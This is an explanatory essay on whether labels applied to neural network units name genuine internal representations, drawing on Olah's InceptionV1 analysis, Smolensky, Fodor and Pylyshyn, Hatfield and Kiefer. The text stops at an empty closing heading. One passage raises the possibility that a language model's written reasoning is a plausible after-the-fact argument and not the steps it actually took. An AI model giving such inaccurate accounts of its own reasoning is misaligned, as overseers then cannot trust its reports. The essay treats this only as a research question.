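# Representations for a neural network and descriptions for the scientist who analyses it

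## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected numerical units. A learning procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections using examples, and nobody decides in advance what the units in the middle of the network will respond to. Researchers who want to know how a trained network gets from a photograph to the answer "sports car" therefore have to study it from outside, as a biologist studies a cell. They describe what they find in ordinary words, saying, for example, that one unit detects edges and another detects dogs' heads. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what such words describe. The words may name something that works as a representation inside the network, or they may be a summary that helps the researcher but that nothing in the network depends on.

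In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and listed wheel detectors among the units in its later layers. Suppose a researcher runs thousands of photographs through the network, finds a wheel in nearly all of those that activate a particular unit most strongly, and labels the unit "wheel". The label records a correlation that she noticed. It could also be read as a claim that the network represents the presence of a wheel and uses this to identify cars, and her photographs are consistent with both readings.

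Labelling of this kind is now routine, and much of it is automated. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), an algorithm compares the images that most activate a unit with a list of concepts and picks the closest match. It drops matches that fall below a threshold, because not every unit has a clear label. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) checked its labels against pictures from Google Images and confirmed 32 out of 64. One unit, whose label "snowy mountain" was confirmed, responded to 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also to about 53% of the other pictures. In a collection where one picture in ten shows a snowy mountain, only about one in six of the pictures that activate this unit would show one, so even this confirmed label fits loosely. The check also did not test what the unit's activity does for the network.

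### Units, weights and activations

A unit holds one number at a time, its activation. Designers arrange the units in layers. In an image classifier, the input units take their numbers from the picture, for instance the brightness of each pixel, and each output unit stands for one possible answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Every connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that in nearly all such networks, a unit multiplies the activation of each sending unit by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function.

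$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of sending unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f$ is often a function that sets negative sums to zero. Suppose three units with activations 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 send to a fourth over weights of 2, 0.5 and −1. The sum is 1.8 + 0.35 − 0.4, so the fourth unit takes the value 1.75. The third unit lowers the sum because its weight is negative. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car unit that is computed in the same way, with incoming weights that favour wheels in the lower part of its patch of the image and windows in the upper part.

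During training, a learning procedure repeatedly gives the network an example, compares the output with the desired answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito point out in *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) that the weights are fixed after training, while a set of activations always belongs to one particular input. "The network represents wheels" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the weights hold a lasting disposition to respond to wheels, or that a passing state stands for a wheel in one photograph while the network processes it. The wheel label on a unit makes these two readings easy to confuse.

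Someone decided what the input and output units stand for. An engineer, for example, chose one output unit to mean "sports car" and trained the network accordingly. No one chose meanings for the hidden units, so a label on a hidden unit needs evidence, unlike a label on an output unit.

### One pass, or updating until nothing changes

The classifier is a feed-forward network, which means that activity moves through it in one direction. The input layer sets the values of the first hidden layer, each hidden layer sets the values of the next layer, and the pass ends when the output layer's values are set. A hidden-layer state is the activity of a layer between input and output during such a pass.

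Other networks update the same units again and again. The standard example is the Hopfield network, after the physicist John Hopfield, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) contains a plain account of it. Every unit connects to every other, and each holds a 0 or a 1, like a black or white pixel. A formula assigns a single number, the energy, to the whole pattern. In a simple version,

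$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

where $s_i$ is the value of unit $i$. A procedure visits the units one at a time and flips a unit's value if the flip lowers the energy. It stops when no flip helps.

For example, a network might have three units, with a weight of 1 between A and B and weights of −1 between A and C and between B and C. It starts with A on and the other two off, which gives an energy of 0. Switching A off would leave the energy at 0, so A stays on. Switching B on lowers the energy to −1, so B comes on. Switching C on would then raise the energy to 1, so C stays off. In a second round, no switch would lower the energy, so the network stays with A and B on. If someone chose those weights to store this pattern, the network has completed it from a fragment. Hopfield compared the process to a ball that rolls through a hilly landscape and stops at the bottom of the nearest valley.

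A settled state is the pattern in which such a network comes to rest, and the patterns it passes through on the way are transient states. Physicists also call a settled state an attractor, the word Europhysics News uses for the stable states towards which a Hopfield network evolves. Not all networks with feedback settle, since some only carry values forward from one word of a sentence to the next.

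Transient states and hidden-layer states both come between input and result, and writers sometimes call both "intermediate", but the difference between them matters to arguments about them. A transient state is an earlier state of the same units that later hold the settled pattern, which overwrites it. A hidden layer has its own units, and later layers take its values unchanged as input.

### Representation, symbol, probe, intervention

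A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. Its content is what it conveys, and its vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries that content. On a paper map, the ink is the vehicle, and the content is that the river runs west of the town. The map is wrong if the river runs east. In the classifier, a vehicle might be a unit's value of 1.75, and its supposed content "there is a wheel here". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) recommends "internal state" as the neutral term for whatever a researcher has measured, before anyone decides whether it is a representation.

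This definition requires that a representation can be wrong, which correlations alone can't establish. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Baker and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a brain region that responds to an outlet exactly as it does to a face. A researcher who looks only at correlations can say that the activity signals "face or outlet", and on that description the region never makes a mistake. Its response to the outlet is an error only if the region's job is to pick out faces. The wheel unit raises the same difficulty. If a photograph of a pizza excites it, the network may have misrepresented the pizza as a wheel, or it may have correctly detected something round with lines running to the centre.

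Many computer scientists use "representation" more loosely. *Zoom In* defines it in its glossary as the space of all activation patterns a layer can have, so every hidden layer automatically has one. This is harmless in engineering, but under this definition nobody could discover that the wheel unit fails to represent wheels.

A symbol is a discrete token that stands for something and that rules move, copy and combine according to its form. An algebra program that replaces "x + 0" with "x" works on symbols because its rule applies to the shape of the expression, whatever x is. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, contrasts symbols, which one can move about and build into larger structures, with nodes embedded in a network. The activation of the wheel unit is a number in a fixed place, and no operation obviously moves it to another place for use there. That alone does not rule out its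 being a representation, since a map of the river represents the river without being a token in a formal system. Beckmann and colleagues attack the view that a representation is just a symbol that stands for some entity in the world. An argument against symbols in networks is also an argument against representations only if one accepts that view.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a network's activity. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to name objects, in which simple probes could recover an object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or output. A probe's success shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can extract, but not whether anything in the network extracts it. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that this probe cannot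 read, as an encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's internal state, made to see how the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) identified features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, which is a network that produces text. Features are properties that researchers have tied to patterns in a network's activity. According to the news summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the researchers gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for "Texas" active on the way to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with the features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". A probe could have found the Texas pattern, but the replacement was needed to show that the answer depends on it.

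### Three questions about one label

Someone who asks whether the wheel unit "really" represents wheels may want to know whether the label is accurate, whether the activation serves as a representation for the rest of the network, or whether the network can examine or report the activation. People often confuse these questions and so treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Accuracy is the most familiar of the three, but it is still hard to establish. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with apples. An experimenter looks for the brain's representation of ripeness using a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. She finds a response that correlates with ripeness, but it actually follows colour and carries no information about ripeness once colour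 is held fixed. She would have noticed this had she used a variety that can be ripe while still green. Similarly, the wheel unit might be responding to dark discs, stretches of road, or anything else that tends to appear in photographs of cars. To separate these possibilities, the researcher needs images of wheels without cars and of cars without visible wheels. She also needs to test the unit on images unrelated to cars. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to the fronts of cars, cat faces and cats' legs, and a researcher who had tested it only on traffic would have labelled it "car" with some confidence.

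A scientist can accurately label a state that has no effect on the rest of the system. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) complain that neuroscientists tend to treat the experimenter as the receiver, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain. A neuron might fire vigorously whenever an animal sees a certain object, so that an onlooker could name the object from the firing rate. But if the rate never influences anything else in the brain, it is not part of how the brain represents the object. Their other example is a thermostat. Ordinarily the heater runs while current flows through the wire, but one could also build a heater that toggles between on and off each time a current passes. The same current would then have a different effect, and measuring the wire alone would not show which heater is connected. The neuroscientist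 Romain Brette, in *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, similarly objects that "neural code" often means a code for the observer and not for the brain.

Beckmann and colleagues apply the complaint to artificial networks. Engineers often feed the activations of a late layer to a second program, which makes good use of them. Beckmann and colleagues call these activations "representations for the scientist", because the engineers picked them out for their own purpose. This is a fair objection to treating the second program's success as proof that the activations mean something to the first network, but it doesn't show that they mean nothing to it, since the first network's output layer also takes them as input. Similarly, the car unit takes the wheel unit's activation as input, if it works as Olah and colleagues describe. A state's consumer is the part of a system that takes the state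 as input and acts on it. Having a consumer makes it more likely that an activation matters to the network, but it doesn't determine what the activation means. A car unit would do nearly as well on most photographs if its input signalled dark discs near the ground rather than wheels.

Access is distinct from both use and meaning. Dennett takes up a remark by Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who hold that what a trained network has learned is present inside it but is not yet "knowledge to the system". His own example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest with no inkling of the excellent evolutionary rationale for doing so. Similarly, a polar bear deals expertly with many kinds of snow, but Dennett thinks it cannot consider snow in general. The phrase "to the system" is confusing because it sounds as though it refers to use. The bear's way of sorting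 snow guides its behaviour, and so may well carry meaning for the bear, but Dennett denies that the bear can think about it. The image classifier is more limited than the bear. Its only outputs are scores for categories, so it cannot report a wheel unit, whatever that unit represents.

Language models do produce reports, but the reports may be inaccurate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has asked whether the reasoning Claude writes out gives the steps it actually took or is sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. When researchers replace a model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" and the model answers "Sacramento", they learn how it arrives at a capital city. They would need another experiment to learn whether the model would mention Texas if asked how it got its answer, and whether that representation would be the reason it did.

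## Serial symbol processing and sub-symbolic networks

In some computer programs, the intermediate states clearly have meanings, because a programmer chose what each one stands for and wrote rules consistent with those meanings. For decades, many cognitive scientists modelled human thinking with such programs. When some of them turned to neural networks in the 1980s, they had to work out how much of the older account still applied.

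### A derivation in symbols

*A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving* (Riley and Smolensky, 1984) describes a symbolic program and a network that solve the same physics problem. A battery drives a current $I$ through two resistors in series, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The battery's voltage, $V_{total}$, divides into $V_1$ across the first resistor and $V_2$ across the second. The problem is to work out what happens to the current and the two voltages when $R_2$ increases while $R_1$ and the battery stay the same.

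By Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance. A 12-volt battery in series with resistors $R_1$ of 2 ohms and $R_2$ of 4 ohms gives a current of 2 amperes, with voltages $V_1$ of 4 volts across the first resistor and $V_2$ of 8 volts across the second. If $R_2$ rises to 10 ohms, the current falls to 1 ampere, $V_1$ falls to 2 volts and $V_2$ rises to 10 volts.

The symbolic program reaches the same answer without numbers. It has a store of expressions and a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. It goes through the list until it finds a rule whose condition matches expressions in the store, adds the expression that the rule's action specifies, and starts again. The store begins with "$R_2$ up", "$R_1$ same" and "$V_{total}$ same", and the program derives the answer from these using four rules.

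| Step | Expressions the rule matches | Expression the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R_2$ up, $R_1$ same | $R_{total}$ up |
| 2 | $V_{total}$ same, $R_{total}$ up | $I$ down |
| 3 | $R_1$ same, $I$ down | $V_1$ down |
| 4 | $V_1$ down, $V_{total}$ same | $V_2$ up |

The tokens are discrete, since the store either contains "$I$ down" or does not. The rules respond only to the shapes of the tokens, so the program would write the same four lines if the marks stood for rainfall and crop prices. The program takes one step at a time, and each step after the first uses the previous step's result. Every line is a complete statement about the circuit, in the same vocabulary as the question and the answer. If a programmer mistyped the third rule so that it added "$V_1$ up", a physicist could identify line 3 as false and still accept lines 1 and 2.

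In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a machine that writes "P" on its tape whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears there. It treats "A&B" and "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)" alike. The machine responds only to the shapes of expressions, yet whenever the original expression is true, the one it writes is also true. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, the central idea of classical cognitive science is that the brain works this way. They add that such a machine need not be serial or store its rules explicitly, but they insist that its expressions have parts and that the processing depends on how those parts fit together.

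### Sub-symbols and the two levels

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, accepts the symbolic model for conscious rule application. For example, a student who has just learned Ohm's law applies it consciously, in words, one step at a time. But perception, fluent speech and an expert's intuition about a circuit don't seem to work this way, and Smolensky assigns them to an "intuitive processor". The traditional assumption was that this processor also applies rules to symbols, but unconsciously, and that its symbols mean roughly what the student's words mean. He calls the approach built on this assumption the symbolic paradigm and his alternative the subsymbolic paradigm.

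On the alternative view, the state of the intuitive processor at any moment is a list of numbers, one per unit, and equations determine how the numbers change. A concept such as "coffee" corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The activity of a single unit is a sub-symbol, a small part of what the older approach treats as one symbol. Smolensky calls the level of everyday concepts the conceptual level and that of the units the subconceptual level.

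Smolensky expects the units to have unfamiliar meanings because he sees a trade-off between the complexity of operations and the complexity of meanings. A symbolic program can perform operations of any complexity on its symbols, so the symbols can have simple meanings. A unit in a network does little more than add up weighted inputs, so he argues that its meaning has to be more complicated. He cites a network that converts English verbs to the past tense. People describe the task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units stand for features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

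Sub-symbolic units can still represent things. The sound unit has a content, though English has no everyday word for it. Fodor and Pylyshyn reject most of Smolensky's programme but agree with him that sub-symbolic theories use representations, which they say are merely finer-grained than those in symbolic theories.

Smolensky's central hypothesis is that the intuitive processor has no complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level. Descriptions in everyday concepts can still be useful, but he expects each to be incomplete, informal or only approximate, as classical mechanics is approximate in a world that obeys quantum mechanics. In *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), he expects the approximation to be good when a network follows verbal rules step by step and rough when it works intuitively. The conceptual description of a symbolic program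 is exact, so one can predict the program's behaviour without considering the hardware. Smolensky formulates the hypothesis in the 1988 article but explicitly declines to argue there that it is true.

Smolensky gives an example of an approximate description. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using forty features, such as whether the room contains a toilet, and built a network with one unit per feature and weights computed from the answers. Given a ceiling and an oven, the network adds a coffee cup but not a fireplace. It behaves as though it had stored summaries of bathrooms, offices and other types of room, but it has no unit for any type of room. Smolensky considers describing the network in terms of such summaries helpful to the analyst and perhaps "merely metaphorical".

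### A network that seems to use Ohm's law

A symbolic rule produces its conclusion on its own. The weights in a network work more like preferences, which Smolensky calls soft constraints. A positive weight between two units favours states in which both are active, and a larger weight favours them more strongly. Other weights can override it, so only the whole set of weights determines a conclusion. Adding a constraint can therefore prevent a conclusion that the network would otherwise have reached.

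Riley and Smolensky's circuit network has 79 units. Fourteen describe the circuit: for each of seven quantities (the current, three resistances and three voltages), one unit indicates whether the quantity changed and another whether it rose. The other 65 each represent a physically possible combination of changes in three of these quantities, such as "$I$ down, $V_1$ down, $R_1$ same". The circuit obeys five equations: the two resistances add up to the total resistance, the two voltages add up to the total voltage, and Ohm's law holds for each resistor and for the whole circuit. Each equation relates three quantities that can rise, fall or stay the same, and 13 of the 27 combinations are possible, which gives 65 units for the five equations. Three of the equations are applications of Ohm's law, so 39 units represent instances of the law and no single unit represents the law itself.

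The network searches for a state with high harmony, a number that works like the energy of a Hopfield network with the sign reversed. A combination unit adds nothing to the harmony while it is off. While it is on, it adds

$$\frac{\text{matches}-\text{mismatches}}{\text{number of links}}-\kappa$$

where the matches are those of its links that agree with the current state of the circuit units, and $\kappa$ sets how strict the comparison is. A unit with four matches and one mismatch adds $0.6-\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is 0.3, switching this unit on raises the harmony by 0.3, and when $\kappa$ is 0.9, switching it on lowers the harmony by 0.3.

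Chance also plays a part. If switching a unit on would raise the harmony by $\Delta H$, the unit comes on with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta H/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the computational temperature. For a gain of 1, this probability is about 62% at a temperature of 2 and over 99% at a temperature of 0.2. During a trial the program gradually lowers $T$ and raises $\kappa$, so that the network starts with loose, nearly random guesses and ends with firm choices that match the permitted combinations exactly.

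Riley and Smolensky fixed the units for the three given facts, set the other circuit units at random, and let the network make 40,000 updates, about 500 per unit. The network gave the right answer in 28 of 30 trials. When they averaged the trials, the unknown quantities settled in the order $R_{total}$, $I$, $V_1$, $V_2$, the same order as the four lines of the symbolic derivation, although nothing in the network specifies an order. Smolensky calls each update a microdecision and each commitment to part of the answer a macrodecision, which he compares to the firing of one symbolic rule. The averaging makes the process look tidier than it is, since the first two quantities settled close together and, within a single trial, a quantity fluctuates at random before it settles on a value.

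Smolensky reports that the model is mathematically guaranteed to answer correctly if it has unlimited time and the problem is well posed, meaning that the given facts determine exactly one answer. An observer could then predict its answers from the circuit laws alone, "as though the model had those laws written down inside it". The network conforms to Ohm's law because of how its designers wired it, without reading a stored statement of the law.

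Outside those ideal conditions, the network and the program behave differently. With less time, the network makes more errors, and even with 500 updates per unit it made two in thirty trials. If a problem gives only the information that $R_2$ rose, $R_1$ fell and the battery stayed the same, the total resistance could have gone either way. None of the program's four rules matches, so it stops without an answer, whereas the network settles on one of the possible answers, which varies between trials. If a problem gives the impossible combination that $R_2$ and the current rose while $R_1$ and the battery stayed the same, the program adds "$I$ down" to a store that already contains "$I$ up". The network moves towards the state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, which may violate Ohm's law.

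These departures are evidence against the claim that the network applies Ohm's law as a hard rule. They are weaker evidence against symbolic processing in general because, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, a symbolic program can also give its rules degrees of strength and apply several at once. The network has the advantage of needing no extra mechanism for this. The example also illustrates only part of Smolensky's hypothesis. Its units stand for changes in current and voltage, concepts a student would use, and the designers assigned these meanings by hand. The example shows how soft constraints can imitate a serial derivation, but not a network working with contents finer than everyday concepts.

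### The objection from structure

Riley and Smolensky acknowledge a serious limitation: their network handles only one circuit, and even for that circuit it needs a separate set of Ohm's-law units for each resistor and another for the whole circuit. In a symbolic system, one can write the law once, with variables, and apply it to any resistor. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a general version of this objection to networks as models of the mind.

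"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares a tape machine with a small network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression "A&B" on the tape contains the expression "A", whereas the first node in the network causes activity in the second but doesn't contain it. The label "A&B" has parts, but it is only the researcher's description of the node. Changing the labels wouldn't affect how the network runs, while changing the symbols on the tape would change what the machine does.

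Fodor and Pylyshyn do not conclude from this comparison that the nodes have meanings only for the researcher. They think both camps believe in internal representations, and they deny only that a network's representations have the right kind of structure. The comparison would not support the stronger conclusion, because the counterpart of a mark on the tape is the activation of a node, and changing an activation changes what the network does next.

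Their main evidence that minds need structure is what they call systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought has its own node, a mind could have one thought and lack the other, like someone who has memorised half a phrase book. It could infer P from "P&Q" but not from "P&Q&R". A designer could add the missing nodes, but then the designer's care, rather than the architecture, would explain the result.

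Replacing each node with a set of features does not help either. For example, a set might list John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people acted on, and loving and hating as the actions. The set is the same whether John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, or John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that networks may at most implement a symbolic system, as electronic circuits implement a program. A theory of the network would then describe the hardware without changing psychological theory.

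Smolensky replies that the objection applies to networks with one unit per concept, but not to those that spread a concept over many units. Following a suggestion Pylyshyn made in a 1984 debate, he starts with the pattern for a cup with coffee, which includes units for hot liquid, a burnt odour, brown liquid touching porcelain, and an upright container with a handle. He then subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee. This removes the container and leaves a pattern that represents coffee, or at least coffee in a cup. Starting from a can with coffee would yield a somewhat different pattern. Coffee is thus a real but approximate constituent of the larger pattern. It varies with context, but the variants overlap enough for the network to process them similarly.

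He also rejects the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs. A network that did so would have an exact description at the conceptual level, which his hypothesis rules out. He concedes that the implementation view, if correct, would be "a genuine defeat" for his research programme.

Fodor and Pylyshyn consider such features the wrong kind of part. Having a handle may belong to the meaning of "cup", but it is not a piece of the word in the way that "Mary" is a piece of "John loves Mary". They also doubt that reasoning could work if constituents varied from one use to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference works because "slower than" names the same relation each time. If it named merely similar relations, they see no account of similarity that would guarantee the conclusion. In 1988 they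 had the stronger argument on this point. The coffee example shows that a pattern can have meaningful parts, but it doesn't explain why anyone who can think one thought about John and the girl can also think the same thought with their roles reversed.

Some networks failed in the way the objection predicts. *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) describes a network trained on a million short texts, such as one in which someone decides to go to the beach and then drives there. Given a new story in which George decides to go to the airport, the network typically continued it with George going to the beach or a restaurant. Holyoak and Hummel conclude that a network needs some way of binding a role, such as "destination", to whatever fills it. Today's language models complete such stories easily, so the failure is not inherent in networks.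 But their success doesn't show whether training has given them something like the constituents Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

### What each side implies about the steps in between

On the symbolic account, every line of a derivation has a meaning, but much of what the machine does between lines does not. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that a conventional computer sends pulses through a large part of its memory each time it looks something up. Those pulses don't represent anything in the task. If a network implements a symbolic system, many of its passing states may be like the pulses. A researcher who labelled those states with concepts from the task would be giving them a meaning they don't have, even if the labels fitted the data well.

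On Smolensky's account, the intermediate states have contents, but there may be no sentence that expresses them. Even in the circuit network, whose units have familiar meanings, the units for total resistance can indicate "up" and then, shortly afterwards, "down". Each value can be read as a claim about the circuit, but neither is a step in a derivation, because the network's next state also depends on many other units.

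Error also works differently in sub-symbolic networks. Smolensky proposes that an internal state represents the world accurately to the extent that it helps the system meet its goals, such as making correct predictions, but that we can't generally trace a failure to a particular state. The mistyped rule produced the false third line of the symbolic derivation, whereas thousands of updates contributed to the circuit network's answers in the two trials it got wrong. This matters if a representation must be able to be wrong, because it is hard to say when a single unit has misrepresented something, though this does not show that the unit has no content.

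The two accounts also look more or less different depending on what counts as a symbol. Holyoak and Hummel distinguish a narrow definition, on which a symbol is an indivisible unit that corresponds to a concept, from a broad one, on which it is any representation that designates something. They prefer the broad definition, which makes a pattern spread over a thousand units as much a symbol as a word is. Asking whether a network contains symbols then amounts to asking whether it contains representations. They think the two camps still disagree about whether a network can build complex representations systematically out of simpler ones.

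## Rules that describe a process and rules that a system represents

The word "follow" covers three different relations between a rule and a system. People say that planets follow laws. It is also natural to say that Riley and Smolensky's circuit network and the symbolic program for the same problem both follow the laws of the circuit, although only the program looks up its rules.

A system's behaviour fits a rule if it matches the rule's predictions, whatever the reason. A system instantiates a rule if some of its states correspond to the terms of the rule and its construction makes those states affect one another as the rule prescribes. A system represents a rule if it stores an expression of the rule, and some part of the system reads that expression and acts on it. A researcher can establish fit by observing behaviour alone. Showing that a system instantiates a rule requires evidence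 about its mechanism, preferably from interventions. To show that a system represents a rule, a researcher has to find the stored expression and show that editing it changes the system's behaviour.

### Planets, a calculator and a chess program

According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period in years equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, with the earth's distance counted as 1. Jupiter's distance is 5.2. An astronomer cubes this to get about 141, takes the square root, and correctly predicts a period of 11.9 years. Jupiter has no state that corresponds to the number 141. The sun's gravity bends Jupiter's path from moment to moment, and this produces an orbit of 11.9 years. Jupiter's motion fits Kepler's law, but only the astronomer does the calculation. It is more plausible that the solar system instantiates Newton's law of gravitation, since the masses and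 distances in that law affect the planets' motion at every moment. Nobody concludes that the planets represent Newton's law, so instantiating a rule can't be enough to represent it.

A pocket calculator adds in binary. To add 6 (0110) and 7 (0111), its circuits add each column, and wherever two 1s meet, a wire carries a 1 into the next column to the left. The result is 1101, or 13. If an engineer cut the wire that takes the carry from the second column to the third, the calculator would show 1001, or 9, which is 4 too low because a carry into the third column is worth 4. The wires perform the carrying that the rule describes, so the calculator instantiates the rule. A device with a complete table of sums would give the same answers without carrying anything, so we can't tell from the answers alone which mechanism produced them.

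The calculator doesn't store the rule for carrying. It may well represent the numbers 6 and 7, but that is different from representing the rule it applies to them. On a programmable calculator, a user can type in a formula for compound interest. The machine keeps the formula in memory and reads it one step at a time, and if the user changes a plus to a minus, the results change. This machine represents the interest formula but only instantiates the rule for carrying. Any machine that reads rules must instantiate others that it doesn't store, because if it needed a stored instruction for reading each stored instruction, it could never start.

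Dennett's example of a chess program is harder to classify. A programmer told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained plenty of explicit representations, but Dennett reports that none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Suppose it scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces could reach. Moves that free the queen would often score well in the opening, because the queen can reach the most squares. The program would then read and apply a rule about reachable squares, and its early queen moves would be a side effect, with no line about queens for a programmer to delete.

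The programmer's remark fits and predicts the program's play, but it is a description for the analyst. Dennett used the example to argue that such a description can be true and useful even if no expression inside the system matches it. The program represents some rules and merely behaves in accordance with others, so the analyst has to ask of each rule whether the program represents it.

### Hatfield on colour vision

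Theories of vision raise the same problem, because they often describe seeing as reasoning. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz held that we see things where they are by making inferences we don't notice. In 1983 the psychologist Irvin Rock described some of these inferences as deductions from unconscious rules. According to Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, a visual system that literally made such inferences would need machinery for drawing conclusions and would have to grasp the content of the premises and conclusions.

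One of his main examples is colour constancy. A blue cup looks much the same in sunlight and in lamplight, although it sends different light to the eye. At each wavelength, the light that reaches the eye ($L$) is the light that falls on the surface ($I$) multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects ($R$):

$$L = I \times R$$

If 40 units of light arrive, the surface may have reflected half of 80 units or 80% of 50 units. The eye receives only $L$, so the visual system can't recover $R$ without a further constraint. Maloney and Wandell showed in 1986 that an approximate solution is possible if natural surfaces and lights each vary in only a few basic ways. They described the visual system's task as "estimating the surface reflectance functions of objects". A surface reflectance function gives $R$ at every wavelength.

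Hatfield objects that this description, taken literally, credits early vision with concepts from modern physics. People developed those concepts only after Newton, but human colour vision is hundreds of thousands of years old. It would not help if the person looking at the cup were a physicist, because early vision seems unable to use most of what we know. That is why the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal.

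Hatfield suggests a weaker reading. If a certain hue regularly occurs with a certain reflectance, then seeing the hue carries information about the reflectance, in Claude Shannon's statistical sense. The system that contains this information need not have access to it, or any idea what reflectance is. Hatfield compares such a system to a computer keyboard, which turns pressure on a key into a symbol that depends on whether the shift key is held down. But we wouldn't say that the keyboard infers anything. In his view, inferring and estimating require premises that encode knowledge in concepts, and the models of colour constancy don't provide any.

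Neural networks show how vision could obey rules without reasoning. As a network settles, its connections make its changes of state conform to a rule. In animals, evolution has presumably shaped these connections. Hatfield describes such rules as instantiated in the network "without being cognitively represented and accessed". He limits the claim to basic features of seeing such as size, shape and colour, and accepts that recognising a table as a table requires concepts, which a network theory would have to explain separately. He still speaks of perceptual representations in such networks, so he denies only that the network represents the rule.

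The historical argument is convincing against the claim that early vision has the physicist's concept of reflectance, but it doesn't rule out that some state in early vision stands for reflectance. The philosopher Michael Tye, whose view Hatfield discusses, holds that an experience of blue represents a surface's reflectance without using any concepts. A chemist can say that a dog smells butyric acid without implying that the dog knows chemistry, and a vision scientist might talk about reflectance in the same way.

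### Kiefer's case for literal inference

In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Kiefer (2017) holds that some networks of this kind literally infer. He takes his account of inference from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. According to Harman, people who draw a conclusion usually start with everything they believe, take in new evidence, and end up with a more coherent set of beliefs that differs as little as possible from the old one, rather than moving along a chain of premises. Kiefer adds that such a change is rational if it tends to lead from truths to truths, and that a process that in fact conforms to this standard is an inference. The process need not be conscious, consult a rule, or work on sentence-like expressions.

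His clearest example is a network that Hinton and Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a proposition, and the chance that the unit is on stands for the proposition's probability. A unit with total input $x$ comes on with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the function that Riley and Smolensky used, with the temperature set to 1. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after one learns the evidence $E$, can take the same form:

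$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=\ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}+\ln\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the street is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. If the street is wet, $x$ is $\ln 0.25+\ln 9$, or $-1.39+2.20=0.81$, and the probability of rain is 69%. A "rain" unit gives the same result if it has a built-in bias of −1.39 and receives 2.20 from an active "wet street" unit. The full model needs further adjustments, for example to account for evidence that fails to appear. As the network settles, its energy tends to fall. Following Hinton and Sejnowski, Kiefer interprets the energy as a measure of how badly the hypotheses fit the evidence and one another. On this reading, settling makes the network's "view" more coherent, as Harman's account requires.

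The network instantiates Bayes' rule but doesn't store it, and Hatfield could accept everything Kiefer says about the mechanism. They disagree about whether an inference needs premises in conceptual form. For Hatfield, having a concept involves connecting it with other concepts, and a system that merely transforms information doesn't do this. Kiefer requires only that the premises be true or false. Neither thinks the network reads Bayes' rule, so even if Kiefer is right about inference, the network doesn't represent the rule.

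Kiefer's weaker requirement makes it harder to exclude the keyboard. Its circuits go from "someone is pressing the A key" to "the user typed an A", and when the first is true, the second usually is too. To exclude the keyboard, he has to explain why its states are not true or false in the relevant sense, and he acknowledges that he has said almost nothing about what gives a state its content. He does answer Nico Orlandi, who regards early visual states as mere detectors, by appealing to the idea that a network can represent the world as a map does, because its overall structure mirrors that of what it represents. But he concedes that this idea may rule out representation, and therefore inference, in simple feed-forward systems.

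### A network that adds on a circle

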